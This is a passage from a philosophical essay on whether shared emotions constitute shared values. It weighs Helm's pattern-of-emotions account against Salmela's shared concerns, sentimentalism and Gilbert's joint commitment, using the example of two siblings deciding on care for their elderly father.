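| Their father settles in, and the carers treat him courteously | Mara, who was afraid for him, is relieved | Tom: relief, or gladness for him |
| A visitor finds him unwashed | Tom is indignant at the home | Mara: indignation, and perhaps shame that they chose the place |
| Tom agrees to a locked ward without telling Mara | Mara resents it | Tom: guilt. An aunt who hears of it: disapproval of Tom |
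| Mara persuades the staff to let him shave himself | Tom is grateful to her | Mara: satisfaction with what she did |
| Their father weeps and asks to go home | Mara feels guilty | Tom: sorrow, and some regret even if he still thinks the move was right |
| They keep him at home, and he lies on the bathroom floor all night | Tom feels remorse | Mara: remorse, or sorrow if she could have done nothing |

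Mara and Tom often ought to feel different things. When she resents what he did about the locked ward, he should feel guilty, and it would be odd for him to resent himself too. In his work on blame, Helm argues that the proper response to a wrong depends partly on whether someone is the perpetrator, the victim or a witness, and on their personal commitments. So the pattern requires each person's emotions to be fitting responses to the other's, and matching emotions sometimes would not be.

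They don't have to feel these things at the same time either. Tom may hear on Thursday that their father was unwashed on Monday. He can also be calm one evening and still fit the pattern, as long as he isn't equally calm about everything in the table.

Suppose instead that Tom mainly cares about avoiding trouble. He is relieved when their father settles in, because the home will stop phoning him. He is annoyed when a visitor finds their father unwashed, because now he has to write a letter. His feelings are close enough to Mara's that she might think they share a value. She could learn more from an incident that causes nobody any trouble, such as a carer making fun of their father, who doesn't notice. This should upset Tom if his focus is their father's dignity, but not if it is his own convenience.

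These emotions need not be shared in the strict sense. Tom's guilt may depend on Mara's resentment, but he could feel it alone in his car with no sense that they are going through anything together. Helm's argument therefore supports the constitutive claim only if a shared value is the whole lasting pattern, which includes the emotions they feel together but is not limited to them. Someone who thinks that sharing a value requires sometimes feeling emotions together would need a further argument.

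### The charge of circularity

Helm explains import in terms of emotions, but he also says that emotions are responses to import. The car matters to him because his emotions form a coherent pattern, and they form that pattern because they respond to the car's mattering. Arruda quotes Helm admitting that the account is circular but denying that the circle is vicious. Helm says similarly that reactive attitudes are appropriate partly because their targets are responsible agents, and that people are responsible agents because they are appropriate targets of reactive attitudes.

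Helm rejects the assumption that either the emotions or the import must come first. The circle would be vicious if he were trying to explain import to someone who had no idea what it was, using emotions that we could understand without it, but he is not trying to do that. Buyers and sellers also depend on each other, since neither can exist without the other, but we can still explain what a sale is by describing how the two are related.

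This reply also lets Helm answer the objection that a pang of guilt is only an effect of a standing disposition to care, as the window's buzzing is an effect of the piano chord. On Helm's view, Mara's guilt differs from the buzzing, which we can describe without mentioning the chord. Her concern for her father's dignity is part of what makes her feeling guilt about humiliating him, and not just an unpleasant feeling, so we can't describe the guilt properly without mentioning that concern. Nor can we describe the disposition to care without mentioning guilt, relief and the other emotions.

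If fear counts as fear for the car only as part of a pattern, it seems nobody could ever feel it for the first time. The natural reply is that later events can affect how we should describe earlier ones. Someone who goes to a café one Sunday for the first time doesn't yet have a habit, but if she goes every week for a year, that visit was the beginning of one. Similarly, whether Mara and Tom's first evening of worry was the beginning of a shared value may depend on what they go on to feel. This has the slightly surprising but not absurd consequence that they might be unable to tell that evening, however carefully they examined their feelings.

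### Does the pattern show constitution or only good evidence?

A critic could accept everything in the table and still reject the constitutive claim, arguing that Mara and Tom share the value because of something other than their pattern of emotions, and that the table only lists what people who share the value ought to feel.

A rational pattern of emotions around something doesn't always constitute that thing, as promises show. If Tom promises Mara that he will visit on Sundays, he ought to feel guilty if he forgets, and she may resent it. They ought both to be pleased if he remembers. These emotions form a rational pattern that we can extend to new cases, such as a Sunday when his car breaks down. They are also good evidence that he made a promise. But the promise consisted in his giving his word, and he would have made it even if neither of them had ever felt anything about it.

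Helm thinks caring is different partly because he accepts the philosopher Donald Davidson's thesis that we should understand mental capacities in terms of rationality. If having a mental state is a matter of fitting into the right rational pattern, we don't need to look for a further state of caring behind Helm's emotions about his car, and it follows fairly directly that the pattern constitutes his caring. But the thesis is controversial. Someone might instead think that caring is an inner state that causes a person's emotions, and that the rational pattern is how other people find out about it. The car example doesn't give a reason to reject this view.

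Helm could also argue by elimination. With a promise, we can point to the moment when Tom gave his word, but it's less clear what we could point to with caring. Believing that something is good doesn't seem to be enough, as the Icelandic sagas example suggested, and having a goal isn't enough if the chess computer has one. I think this is the better argument, because someone who rejects Davidson's thesis could accept it.

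Helm's argument depends on ruling out the alternatives, and there are more of them for shared values than for one person's caring. People might share a value through what Gilbert calls a joint commitment, which they make by expressing their readiness to one another, much as someone gives his word. Helm also speaks of joint commitment, but he thinks that reactive attitudes constitute it, which Gilbert would dispute. Until he rules out her alternative, his argument strongly supports the view that people who share a value ought to feel certain things, but gives weaker support to the view that sharing it consists in feeling them. An obvious test is whether a person whose depression has flattened all her emotions can still share the value.

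### Does the pair have to be a subject?

In "Plural Agents", Helm argues that in accounts of shared action like Gilbert's and Michael Bratman's, people act together intentionally, but the group itself isn't doing anything that it finds worthwhile. He concludes that they don't share the activity in a "deeper sense". Stephen Butterfill objects in his lecture notes, *Aggregate Animals, Aggregate Subjects*, that the "deeper sense" is only a metaphor, and that the problem is to make it precise.

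Butterfill takes Helm to want an "aggregate subject", which is a subject with other subjects among its parts. He compares it to the Portuguese man o' war, a sea creature that looks like a jellyfish but consists of many polyps. Its tentacles drag prey towards polyps that digest it, and it makes sense to say that the whole animal is eating. But the polyps are physically joined, and Mara and Tom are not, so something else would have to make the brother and sister one subject.

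Helm's answer is presumably the pattern of emotions. Bustion's theological dissertation, *Autonomy and the Bonds of Love*, uses Helm's work to argue that the Holy Spirit is a plural person. Bustion describes a plural person as one rational agent "supervening" on a group of friends, which means that nothing about the plural person could be different unless something about the friends were different too. On this reading, Helm isn't adding a third mind to Mara's and Tom's. But then it's unclear what saying that the pair cares adds to saying that Mara's and Tom's emotions are connected in the right way.

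The constitutive claim may not need a group subject at all. Butterfill (2025) distinguishes three strategies for explaining shared intentions, which we can apply to shared values:

- On the plural subject strategy, Mara and Tom would have one state of caring between them, as siblings have one parent between them.
- On the aggregate strategy, the pair would be a subject in its own right, and it would be the pair that cared.
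- On the reductive strategy, there would be only Mara's and Tom's own emotions and other mental states, arranged in a certain structure.

The table is compatible with the reductive strategy, since every emotion in it belongs to a particular person. Helm might reply that this strategy loses the difference between a group that cares about something and individuals who merely cooperate. But we could still distinguish them by asking whether the individuals' emotions are connected in the way he describes. Mara can also regard the value as "ours" without there being a further subject who holds it, just as she can say "our childhood" without thinking that the pair had a childhood in addition to hers and Tom's.

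### Consistent emotions and bad values

Arruda allows that Helm's circle may not be vicious, but she doubts that a rational pattern can justify the emotions in it. She thinks the pattern is only procedurally rational, because people can use it to check whether a new emotion is consistent with the emotions they already give weight to. They can't use it to judge whether any of these emotions is appropriate in itself or which to favour when two conflict, and it gives them no independent standpoint from which to assess their norms.

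Much of this is compatible with the constitutive claim, which leaves open whether a shared value is good. For example, a family that prizes revenge may be indignant together about an old insult and ashamed of any cousin who forgives it. Their emotions can be consistent even if they are thoroughly bad, and Helm's account correctly implies that the family shares a value.

Arruda's point about conflict matters more to Mara and Tom. Mara might feel guilty about overriding her father's refusal and relieved that he is no longer alone at night. Both emotions could belong to patterns that she shares with Tom. Helm's account may explain what they are reasoning from, but they still have to work out which emotion to act on.

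Arruda also asks whether Helm's view leads to relativism, a worry Helm himself raises in his talk for The Table. If a community's emotions constitute its norms, then whatever the community thinks is right seems to be right. Fashion works this way on McGeer's account, since a man can be wrong to think that his white knee-socks are fashionable, but the people who set the fashion can't all be wrong about it. It would be harmless if the dishwasher rule were like this, but more troubling if the same were true of how a family should treat a helpless old man.

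Helm replies with an example from the history of science. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and thought they could see it in a candle flame. But things gain mass when they burn, if we count the soot and other products, and the theory couldn't explain this. So people's experience can count against the concepts that shape it. Helm thinks emotions can do the same, because concepts shape them too. He imagines still being afraid of a neighbour's German Shepherd that bit him ten years ago, although it is now arthritic and losing its teeth. His fear conflicts with his judgement that the dog is harmless, and it can do so only because both involve the concept of danger.

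A family might discover a mistake in a similar way. Suppose sons in Mara and Tom's family have always left the care of their parents to daughters, and nobody has resented it. If Tom still feels guilty when he drives home and leaves Mara to do the washing, his guilt is some evidence that the family is wrong about what a son owes. Helm hopes people can reach an equilibrium between their emotions, the concepts that shape those emotions and a theory that justifies their norms.

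The analogy is imperfect, because the results of weighing a burnt candle don't depend on what chemists have learned to expect. Tom learned what to feel guilty about from the same family whose norms are in question. If they had brought him up more thoroughly, he might not have felt guilty as he drove home. Criticism would then have to come from outside the family, and Helm wants it to come from the moral community, which includes all persons. Arruda calls this a promissory note, since *Communities of Respect* is mainly about smaller groups, which Helm treats as non-moral.

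She also questions whether he can separate moral from non-moral communities so sharply, since people have special moral obligations to their families and friends. Mara and Tom, for example, are asking what they owe their father as his children, which a stranger doesn't owe him. If a family's norms are non-moral, this obligation seems to be non-moral too, like the rule about the dishwasher, unless the community of all persons also has norms about how people should treat their parents.

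## Whether emotions make values or respond to them

Do Mara and Tom share a value because they feel an emotion together, or do they feel it together because they already share the value? Most people would probably say that they already share the value, and that they were upset in their father's kitchen because they both care how he is treated.

The priority question is whether we need to mention shared feelings to say what sharing a value is, or need to mention the shared value to say what the feelings are, or both. This is a question about explanation, not about which came first in time. A brother and sister who had never thought much about dignity might come to care about it after an awful night in a hospital corridor, and their shared distress could still be only a cause of the shared value.

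If the shared value comes first in this sense, the constitutive claim is false. We could fully explain what it is for Mara and Tom to share a value without mentioning what they feel together, so their feelings could only be an effect or a sign of it, however reliable. If the feelings come first, sharing the value consists in having them, and the claim is true. If neither comes first, as Helm thinks, the claim may be true, but its defender still has to show that sharing the value consists in the concern and the feelings together.

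### Salmela's shared concerns

The sociologist Randall Collins comes close to saying that emotions create values. *Shared emotions* (Salmela, 2012) describes Collins's account of rituals, in which people gather apart from outsiders, attend to the same thing, and catch one another's mood as they sing, dance or chant. The energy this produces attaches to whatever symbols are at hand, such as an emblem or a slogan. On this account, a crowd values its flag because of what it once felt around it. Salmela objects that people plausibly need some shared attitudes beforehand. For example, when supporters of two opposing clubs watch the same goal, only the scoring side's supporters cheer.

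Salmela therefore starts from concerns, a term he uses broadly for desires, aversions, attachments, interests and cares. A person has an emotion when she perceives that something has helped or harmed one of her concerns. People share an emotion when they share a concern, evaluate an event similarly in the light of it, and fall into step through mimicry and contagion, while each is aware that the others feel the same. How strongly they share the emotion depends mainly on how strongly they share the concern:

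- *Weakly.* Each person has a private concern, and the concerns happen to overlap. In a stock-market panic, every shareholder fears for their own money.
- *Moderately.* Each person commits privately to the concern, often partly because the others have it, and all of them believe that the rest have it too. Liverpool fans share a concern for their club in this way, but any of them can give it up for reasons of their own.
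- *Strongly.* The members commit themselves to the concern together, and may revise the commitment only for reasons that are acceptable from the group's point of view. They also succeed or fail together, as a footballer wins a match only if her team does. Salmela's examples include orchestras, friends and parents.

He prefers this measure to Schmid's, which relies on people experiencing a feeling as "ours", because people can feel merged with one another even when they have little in common. In Schmid's symphony example, the players and the audience may feel the same joy. But an intense feeling of unity would hide the fact that the players had committed themselves as a group to playing well, whereas each listener only hoped for a good concert.

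Holding a value together seems to require a strongly shared concern. If Tom would see losing his concern for their father's dignity as nobody's business but his own, he and Mara share that concern moderately at most.

Salmela also cites a study by Bourgeois and Hess, who found that people mimicked happiness even in strangers, but mimicked anger and sadness only in members of their own group. This is some evidence against the view that a mood will spread through any crowd and create a bond where there was none. But it doesn't show that a shared concern has to come first, since people can belong to the same group without caring about the same things.

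Salmela also allows for influence in the other direction. He says that even a weakly shared emotion can make people aware that their concerns converge, and so help turn them into a group with a joint commitment. Neighbours who are each frightened for their own house during a flood might end up caring about the whole street. But here, as in Thonhauser's similar suggestion, the shared fear is only a cause of the shared concern.

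### Can we describe a concern without mentioning emotions?

If Salmela's order of explanation is right, we should be able to say what a concern is without mentioning emotions. This is easy for some concerns. We can describe a person's thirst by what would quench it and what she does to get a drink, and a team's aim of winning the league by what its members agreed. But a value is more like a care than a thirst, and Deonna and colleagues list "cares", "concerns" and "attachments" among the ordinary words for emotional dispositions. If they are right, part of what we mean when we say that Tom cares about his father's dignity is that he is prone to indignation, relief and shame about it.

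Salmela uses emotions to explain which of a person's concerns have value for that person. He imagines a drug addict who is satisfied when he gets the drug and angry with anyone who interferes. The addict also sincerely judges that he should quit, is ashamed of his relapses, and is proud of the periods when he stays clean. Salmela concludes that abstinence has value for the addict and the drug does not, however strong his concern for it. Following Helm, Salmela says that a coherent pattern of feelings and judgements "manifests" the value of a concern, as though the value were already there. But he also says that the addict has committed himself to abstinence "by virtue of" such a pattern, which suggests that the commitment consists in the pattern.

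Salmela has a good reply. We define fragility in terms of breaking, but a glass is fragile before it breaks, and breaking isn't what makes it fragile. Similarly, Tom's concern could be a disposition to feel certain things, while each pang of shame still arises from the concern. Salmela could no longer claim to explain emotions by something wholly different from them, but he could still say that strangers must share a concern before they can weep together.

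This partly supports the constitutive claim, which is about a lasting pattern that includes people's standing tendencies to feel. But the support extends only to tendencies that Mara and Tom each have. On Salmela's account, people make a concern strongly shared by committing themselves to it collectively, and it isn't obvious that such a commitment has to involve any feeling.

The bereaved parents are the hardest case for Salmela. They never agreed to care about their child. He says that they grew into an understanding of their relationship to the child and to each other, and that their emotions, attitudes and actions are evidence of it. But there doesn't seem to be much to this unspoken commitment apart from the ways they worried, hoped and acted in response to one another. A defender of the constitutive claim can therefore say that the connected emotions were at least part of the commitment.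 This would be much less plausible for a sports team that signed a contract.

In *The Appropriateness of Political Emotions* (2025), Szanto and Tietjen reject the demand to say whether emotions or concerns come first. They say that the two "co-constitute each other". People's emotions depend on what they care about, but having emotions is part of how they come to care about anything. They mention people whose grief for distant victims of a war leads them to care about more people than before. It is hard to tell, though, whether the grief creates a new concern or reveals an old one. Etinson (2022), in *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and 'Des Cannibales'*, describes someone who neglects old friendships for years, feels a nagging guilt, and only then realises how much they matter to him. It is natural to say that he valued them all along, but his years of guilt may be a large part of what makes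 this true, so the case doesn't favour Salmela over Szanto and Tietjen.

### Scheler on values that exist anyway

So far the priority question has been about holding a value. Philosophers ask a similar question about what makes something valuable or bad. Is humiliating a helpless man bad because people respond to it with shame and indignation, or do they respond that way because it is bad? The two questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers.

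Scheler thinks that values exist independently of anyone's mind and that we discover them through feeling. De Vecchi explains that he means a special act of "feeling value", which can give rise to emotions but is neither an emotion nor sense perception. When a carer talks over her father's head, Mara first feels the indignity of it, and her anger follows. Scheler also distinguishes values from the goods that bear them. If two friends fall out, their friendship ends, but the value of friendship is unchanged.

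Scheler ranks values in four levels, rising from the agreeable through vital values and the values of persons to the holy. One of his tests of rank is divisibility, which De Vecchi uses to judge how sharable a value is. The less people have to divide a value to enjoy it, the higher it ranks. Because people can enjoy agreeable things together only by dividing them, Scheler thinks that conflicts of interest are inherent in the agreeable. He claims that worshipping the holy together unites people more closely than anything else. De Vecchi adds a class of values, taken from the philosopher Wilhelm Schapp, that people can enjoy only together. Solidarity is one of them, whereas a person can enjoy a painting alone.

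The test is more useful for identifying values people need not fight over than for identifying values that will unite them. Montaigne, whom Etinson quotes, had seen his neighbours in sixteenth-century France torture one another in the name of duty and religion, even though the holy was not scarce. Scheler could reply that the two sides disagreed about what was holy, and that only worship of the same thing unites people. In that case, unity depends on what people come to agree about, and indivisibility only removes one obstacle to it. Divisible goods can also unite people, as when a family quarrels over the slices of a birthday cake but is still united by having one every year.

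Realists about values hold that values exist independently of the emotions that respond to them. This is compatible with the constitutive claim, which concerns what it is to share a value. Similarly, climbing a mountain together consists in what the climbers do, even though the mountain is there whether or not anyone climbs it.

John Mackie argued that values of the kind Scheler's realism requires would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need an equally strange faculty to detect them. McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, complains that philosophers who posit such a faculty liken it vaguely to the senses but can't explain how it works the way we can explain how sight works. This complaint is one reason it is attractive to explain values through human responses.

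### Sentimentalism

Sentimentalists hold that what is valuable depends in some way on human emotions. Modern sentimentalists usually say that the funny is what *merits* amusement. This is an example of the fitting-attitude analysis, on which having a value is just meriting a certain attitude. Teroni discusses it in *Emotions as Value Enablers*. The crudest version of sentimentalism identifies the funny with whatever makes people laugh, and the shameful with whatever makes them ashamed. Few philosophers accept it, because people laugh at jokes that aren't funny and are ashamed of accents that aren't shameful.

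Teroni argues that this view doesn't make emotions an ingredient of every value. If someone doubts that a joke is funny, you have to point to its timing and incongruity, which make it funny. Replying that it amused you doesn't help. Amusement is an "enabler", meaning that nothing would be funny if amusement didn't exist, but it isn't one of the features that make this joke funny. A promise works similarly. Your promise to help a friend gives you a reason to help only if nobody forced you to make it, but the fact that nobody forced you isn't a further reason.

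This distinction makes it harder to argue from sentimentalism to the constitutive claim. An enabler can be necessary without being part of what it enables. So even if there could be no values without emotions, it wouldn't follow that emotions are part of any value, let alone that *shared* emotions are part of sharing one.

Allan Gibbard applies the sentimentalist idea to morality in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Roughly, he thinks that an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. For Gibbard, someone who says that a feeling makes sense is expressing acceptance of norms that permit it, not reporting a fact about it. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, identifies this norm-expressivism as the claim that unifies the book. If Mara tells Tom that he was wrong to agree to the locked ward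 behind her back, she is expressing her acceptance of norms that call for guilt from him and anger from her.

Gibbard has to say what guilt is without mentioning wrongness, or he will have explained wrongness in terms of itself. Nye, in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, expects the strongest initial resistance to his approach to come from philosophers who think that guilt already includes a moral judgement. This is much the same problem as the one about concerns. Gibbard's explanation can work if Mara's guilt is only a painful feeling that makes her want to apologise, but it is circular if feeling guilty means seeing herself as having wronged her father.

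McDowell discusses the same difficulty through jokes. We can identify nausea without the idea of something being nauseating, so we may first have the response and then project it onto the world. Amusement is harder to isolate. It can't just be an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh from embarrassment. Perhaps we can identify it only as finding something comic, in which case the response can't come first. Philosophers disagree about whether values give rise to our sentiments or the reverse. McDowell suggests that perhaps neither comes first, and compares them to siblings rather than to parent and child.

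He takes this thought from David Wiggins, who calls psychological states and their objects "equal and reciprocal partners". On this view, people refine their capacity to be humiliated along with their sense of what is humiliating, and we can't explain either without the other. This is the metaethical counterpart of Helm's view about caring. Someone could accept either view without the other, because Wiggins's pairs link a kind of response to a property of things, while Helm's patterns link one person's feelings to another's.

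### A village united by hatred

Imagine a village that hates its one family of newcomers. The hatred is a shared emotion by any reasonable standard, since the villagers feel it in one another's company, each villager's hatred depends on that of the others, and they regard it as theirs. If shared emotions create values, it seems that the newcomers really are hateful and that the villagers are right to hate them.

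The constitutive claim does not have this consequence, just as it did not in the case of the family that prized revenge. The objection applies to a different view, that people make something good or bad by feeling the same way about it. That view might appeal to someone because it would explain both kinds of value at once.

Sentimentalists answer with the idea of fittingness. An emotion is fitting if its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. Fear, for example, is fitting if its object is dangerous. Szanto and Tietjen, drawing on Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is wise or morally good. Amusement at a joke may be fitting even if it would be unwise to show it at a funeral. It may also be fitting but morally bad, if the joke is cruel. Conversely, if someone threatens to kill thousands of people unless you get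 angry with a harmless stranger, it may be morally right to get angry if you can, but the stranger has done nothing to make anger fitting.

Fittingness also has degrees. Mild irritation may fit a colleague's remark that doesn't merit rage, and anger at an insult may no longer be fitting after a sincere apology. An unfitting emotion can still be understandable. Szanto and Tietjen give the example of envying a neighbour who only looks rich. The envy is unfitting because he has little to envy, but you are justified in feeling it as long as you have no way of knowing that.

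None of these assessments depends on how many people feel the emotion. McDowell points out that people might all come to prefer the same flavour of ice cream, and that this would be a coincidence of tastes, not the discovery of a truth. There can be truths about what is funny or cruel only if there are better and worse reasons for responding one way or another. So the villagers need to point to something about the newcomers that merits hatred. Saying "we all hate them" doesn't do this, just as saying "the joke amused me" doesn't show that the joke is funny. The villagers are unlikely to find a good reason, since on Szanto and Tietjen's account, to hate someone is to condemn the whole person for a few traits or actions and to treat these as unchangeable.

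Szanto and Tietjen also offer a way to criticise the villagers without relying on any values the villagers reject. They ask whether an emotion reflects what really matters to the people who feel it. Hating communities, they argue, say they want to be rid of an evil, but they really care about belonging together and feeling superior, and they need someone to hate in order to do both. The villagers' hatred is unfitting because the newcomers don't matter to the villagers in the way the hatred implies.

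This is a shrewd account of many hate groups, and it has the advantage that the villagers might recognise themselves in it. But it does not fully answer the objection. A group might care sincerely and consistently about ethnic purity, with no hidden envy and no need for an enemy. Its fear of immigrants would then reflect what really matters to it, and so would pass the test. To say that the fear is still unfitting, we have to ask the older question of whether the immigrants threaten anything worth protecting.

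### What the reply costs

The sentimentalist has escaped the objection by separating fittingness from agreement. If the villagers' hatred is unfitting even though they all feel it, then sharing it does not make the newcomers hateful. The same must hold for admirable feelings, so when an act of kindness moves a whole congregation, their shared feeling is not what makes the act good.

Sentimentalists still have to say where the standards of fittingness come from. For Gibbard, people who call the villagers' hatred unwarranted are expressing norms they accept. They can do so with complete conviction and give reasons. But the villagers can express the opposite norms just as firmly, and Gibbard's account of what each side is doing doesn't by itself settle who is right.

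Etinson reads Wiggins as holding that a moral judgement is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of our other values. People can make mistakes by this standard. Someone who believes in helping others when it requires little sacrifice may walk past a drowning child because he overestimates the risk to himself. But a complete egoist may have no other values that count in favour of the child, and a consistent hater may have none that count in favour of the newcomers. Etinson points out that if truth depended on each person's own standpoint, people who seemed to disagree about the child would be answering different questions.

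Wiggins hopes that human nature gives people enough in common to prevent this. He supports the hope with Montaigne's essay on the Tupinambá of Brazil, whose practice of killing and eating captured enemies horrified Europeans. Montaigne explained that they did it for revenge, a motive his readers understood, and argued that it was more barbarous to torture a living man than to eat a dead one. A Frenchman who thought this over could come to condemn some of what his own side did. Wiggins cares less about which judgements everyone already accepts than about which ones could win agreement through reasonable persuasion.

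That is a sensible place to look for objectivity, but Montaigne's essay also gives a reason for caution. When the Tupinambá saw the Portuguese execute prisoners by burying them to the waist, shooting them full of arrows and then hanging them, they began to do the same. The two peoples had converged on a crueller practice. Wiggins can rightly say that this wasn't reasonable persuasion. But "reasonable" then has to exclude much of the agreement people actually reach, so the fact that a particular group shares a feeling is no longer what makes it fitting.

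Realists and sentimentalists therefore agree about Mara and Tom. Suppose that after a year of visits they are both worn out, and together they sincerely come to feel that there is nothing shameful in leaving their father in front of a television all day. Both would say that this change may mean his dignity is no longer one of their shared values, but that it doesn't make the arrangement any more dignified for him.

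## Accounts of shared values that need no shared emotion

Suppose Mara and Tom agree that their father's dignity will count for more than money or convenience in any decision about him. Tom keeps to the agreement. He turns down a cheap care home because the residents have to undress in a communal washroom, and he asks about washrooms at the next one. But he isn't indignant about the communal washroom or relieved when the next home has private ones, and nothing else that affects his father's dignity moves him either. On Helm's account he and Mara don't share the value, because only she has the required pattern of emotions.

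Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman have each given an account on which two people may fully share a value without feeling anything. Gilbert thinks that sharing a value depends on a commitment people make together, and Bratman thinks it can consist in their policies about how to reason together. If either has described a genuine way of sharing a value, shared emotion is not necessary for sharing one.

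### Believing something as a body

Gilbert gave her account in "Shared Values, Social Unity, and Liberty" (2005). In passages that De Vecchi quotes, she says that a person who has values must believe that certain items have a certain value, so she treats the question of what shared values are as a question about shared beliefs. Her answer, which Wojciech Żełaniec quotes in *Augur Augurem Videns... Belief and Make-Believe in Social Life*, is that people share a value if and only if they are jointly committed to believe as a body that the item in question has that value.

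Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, explains joint commitment by starting with one person's decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then criticises herself. She has made a mistake even if she chose the café on a whim, because she hadn't changed her mind. Her decision commits her until she drops it, which she can do whenever she likes. A joint commitment also comes from the will, but it takes the wills of two or more people, who commit themselves as one. Each must express readiness to be committed with the others, and they must all know that everyone has done so. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's", that is enough to commit them jointly.

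Since Bob and Lily made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone. If Bob walks off the dance floor, he breaks the commitment without ending it. One exception is when people agree in advance that one of them may cancel it.

To believe something "as a body" is to act and speak together as much like a single believer as possible. Gilbert's example is Betty and Joe, who are jointly committed to believe that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. If Joe tells Betty that he is about to prove an important theorem, she must not look amazed or make a disparaging remark. Gilbert calls Betty and Joe a "plural subject", by which she means only that they are jointly committed in some way. She does not think that this creates a group mind.

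A joint commitment also gives the parties the standing to make demands on one another and to rebuke one another for not complying. If Anna and Marco have jointly committed to wait for Roberta and Marco starts to leave, Anna can call him back. A robber who says "Give me your money!" has no such standing. Having the standing to rebuke someone doesn't always justify doing so. Mara may have the standing to rebuke Tom for joking about their father's incontinence and still be wrong to do it at a funeral.

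According to De Vecchi, Gilbert holds that shared values unite people by entitling them to intervene in one another's lives. But a commitment to a goal or a rule could unite a group equally well, so Gilbert concludes that social groups don't need shared values.

Anderson (2020), in *Can a Wise Society be Free?*, discusses Gilbert's argument, made elsewhere, that a society becomes less free as it becomes wiser. It becomes wiser by adding true value judgements to those it already holds, but each addition gives its members grounds for rebuking one another over a new range of actions. Anderson objects that Gilbert treats a society's freedom as the sum of its members' freedom, although she denies that its beliefs are the sum of theirs. He also suggests that a wise society would value freedom and so limit the rebukes. Even if he is right about societies, a brother and sister like Mara and Tom still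 lose some freedom, because once they are jointly committed, each can call the other to account for things that used to be private.

The commitment leaves them free to disagree inwardly. On Gilbert's account, as Anderson explains it, a member who denies the group's judgement can be rebuked, but one who says "I know the group judges this, but personally I think it's false" need not be. So Tom could say to Mara, "I know we've put his dignity first, but personally I don't think it matters any more", and they would still share the value. This sounds reasonable for one doubter in a church of ten thousand, but odd for a pair, because one doubter is half the group.

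### Remorse without anyone feeling remorseful

Gilbert treats emotions in the same way. According to León and Zahavi's *How we feel*, she holds that a group's excitement consists in its members' joint commitment to be excited as a body. Alice, Ben and Chris, for example, might be jointly committed to being excited about Stella's prize. If Alice then bursts out angrily that Stella wins everything, Ben and Chris can rebuke her. Their collective emotion consists in what they do in public, and none of them has to be excited in private.

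Suppose a hospital hid a surgeon's mistakes, and its present board members, who all joined later, find out. They apologise to the families, pay for the patients' care, change the rules, and correct any colleague who makes light of what happened. On Gilbert's account, the board can be remorseful even if none of its members feels any guilt.

She reaches this view partly by rejecting two simpler ones. The first, that a group's guilt is the sum of its members' guilt about what they each did, fails because the governors each did nothing wrong, and the group feels guilty about what the hospital did. The second, that every member feels guilty about the group's action, gets the object of the guilt right but still doesn't explain how the group itself can feel guilty. Gilbert also doubts that guilt requires any particular sensation, even in one person. In her phrase, "a pang is a pang is a pang", and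 only the person's judgement about what was done makes it a pang of guilt. She allows that the governors might feel pangs because of their joint commitment, but the commitment doesn't require them to.

Burleigh Wilkins objected that if an account says members may feel guilty, it also allows that they may not. Remorse is then hard to distinguish from a correct official response to wrongdoing. Petersson similarly argues in *Collective Guilt Feelings* that groups as such can't feel guilty in the morally relevant sense, and that we should understand collective guilt through the feelings of individuals.

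Gilbert's best answer is that we distinguish remorseful institutions from insincere ones by their conduct, not by whether their leaders show emotion. An insincere hospital apologises on its lawyers' advice and changes nothing, while a remorseful one continues to put things right after press coverage has ended. This is a good account of what people usually want from hospitals, but some families may also want somebody to feel sorry, and institutional remorse of this kind would not give them that.

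León and Zahavi argue that joint commitment isn't necessary for collective emotions. From two or three months, babies exchange looks and smiles with their caregivers, taking turns as people do in conversation. In the "still-face" experiment, an adult plays with a baby as usual and then holds her face motionless. Babies as young as two months smile, gesture and make sounds to get her to respond again, and when this fails they look away and become distressed. They seem to have been sharing something with her. But Gilbert says that people must have the concept of joint commitment in order to make one, and it would be strange to credit a two-month-old with the concept of a binding commitment between wills.

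The experiment shows that babies expect a response, which is less than sharing an emotion, so Gilbert could deny that they share one. She could also accept that they do and keep her account of shared values, since babies do not value things like dignity. León and Zahavi themselves think that her account of shared emotion fits some cases. For example, the members of a secretive group might agree to treat anyone who betrays its secrets with contempt, and then rebuke a member who shows mercy. But León and Zahavi say this is hardly a paradigm of shared feeling.

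Someone could use Gilbert's account of emotion to rescue the constitutive claim, at least nominally. If Mara and Tom committed themselves to be indignant as a body on their father's behalf, they would have a collective emotion to go with their shared value, even though Tom still felt nothing. Defenders of the claim shouldn't rely on this argument, because the indignation is only another thing that Tom has undertaken to express.

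### Is a value just one more thing to believe?

De Vecchi objects that Gilbert treats values like any other object of belief. On Gilbert's account, a couple's joint commitment to believe that it will rain has the same form as a joint commitment to believe that justice matters. Gilbert doesn't ask whether some values are easier to share than others, or whether a group that holds an essentially collective value, such as solidarity, is likely to last longer or be better to belong to. The standing to intervene can't explain what is distinctive about sharing values, because any joint commitment gives people that standing.

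De Vecchi also says that Gilbert reduces values to beliefs, which seems unfair. One can explain what it is for people to hold a value together without explaining what makes things valuable. Gilbert also claims that a wise society makes *true* value judgements, which suggests that she thinks they are about something beyond the judgements themselves.

Gilbert can reply to the main complaint, that she treats all commitments alike, by arguing that generality is an advantage. She uses one idea, joint commitment, to explain why people may rebuke one another over a walk, a rule or a value. The differences come from what people commit themselves to. A couple jointly committed to the importance of justice will face far more demands than a couple jointly committed to the belief that it will rain. This reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why solidarity might hold a group together better than a shared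 belief about the weather. She could leave that question to sociologists.

The more serious difficulty is that Gilbert starts from belief. A reading group might be jointly committed to believe that the Icelandic sagas are great literature, and talk accordingly, without any member caring about them or ever choosing to read one. Even if valuing something requires believing that it is good, which Kubala denies, it doesn't follow that valuing consists in that belief. Gilbert can repair this, because her 2015 paper lists valuing a thing separately from believing a proposition among what people can commit themselves to do as a body. Mara and Tom would then have to imitate a single person who valued their father's dignity, and such a person makes sacrifices and protests when someone is rude to him. The reading group would likewise have to read the sagas. But everyone in a group could still imitate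 someone who values a thing even if none of them values it.

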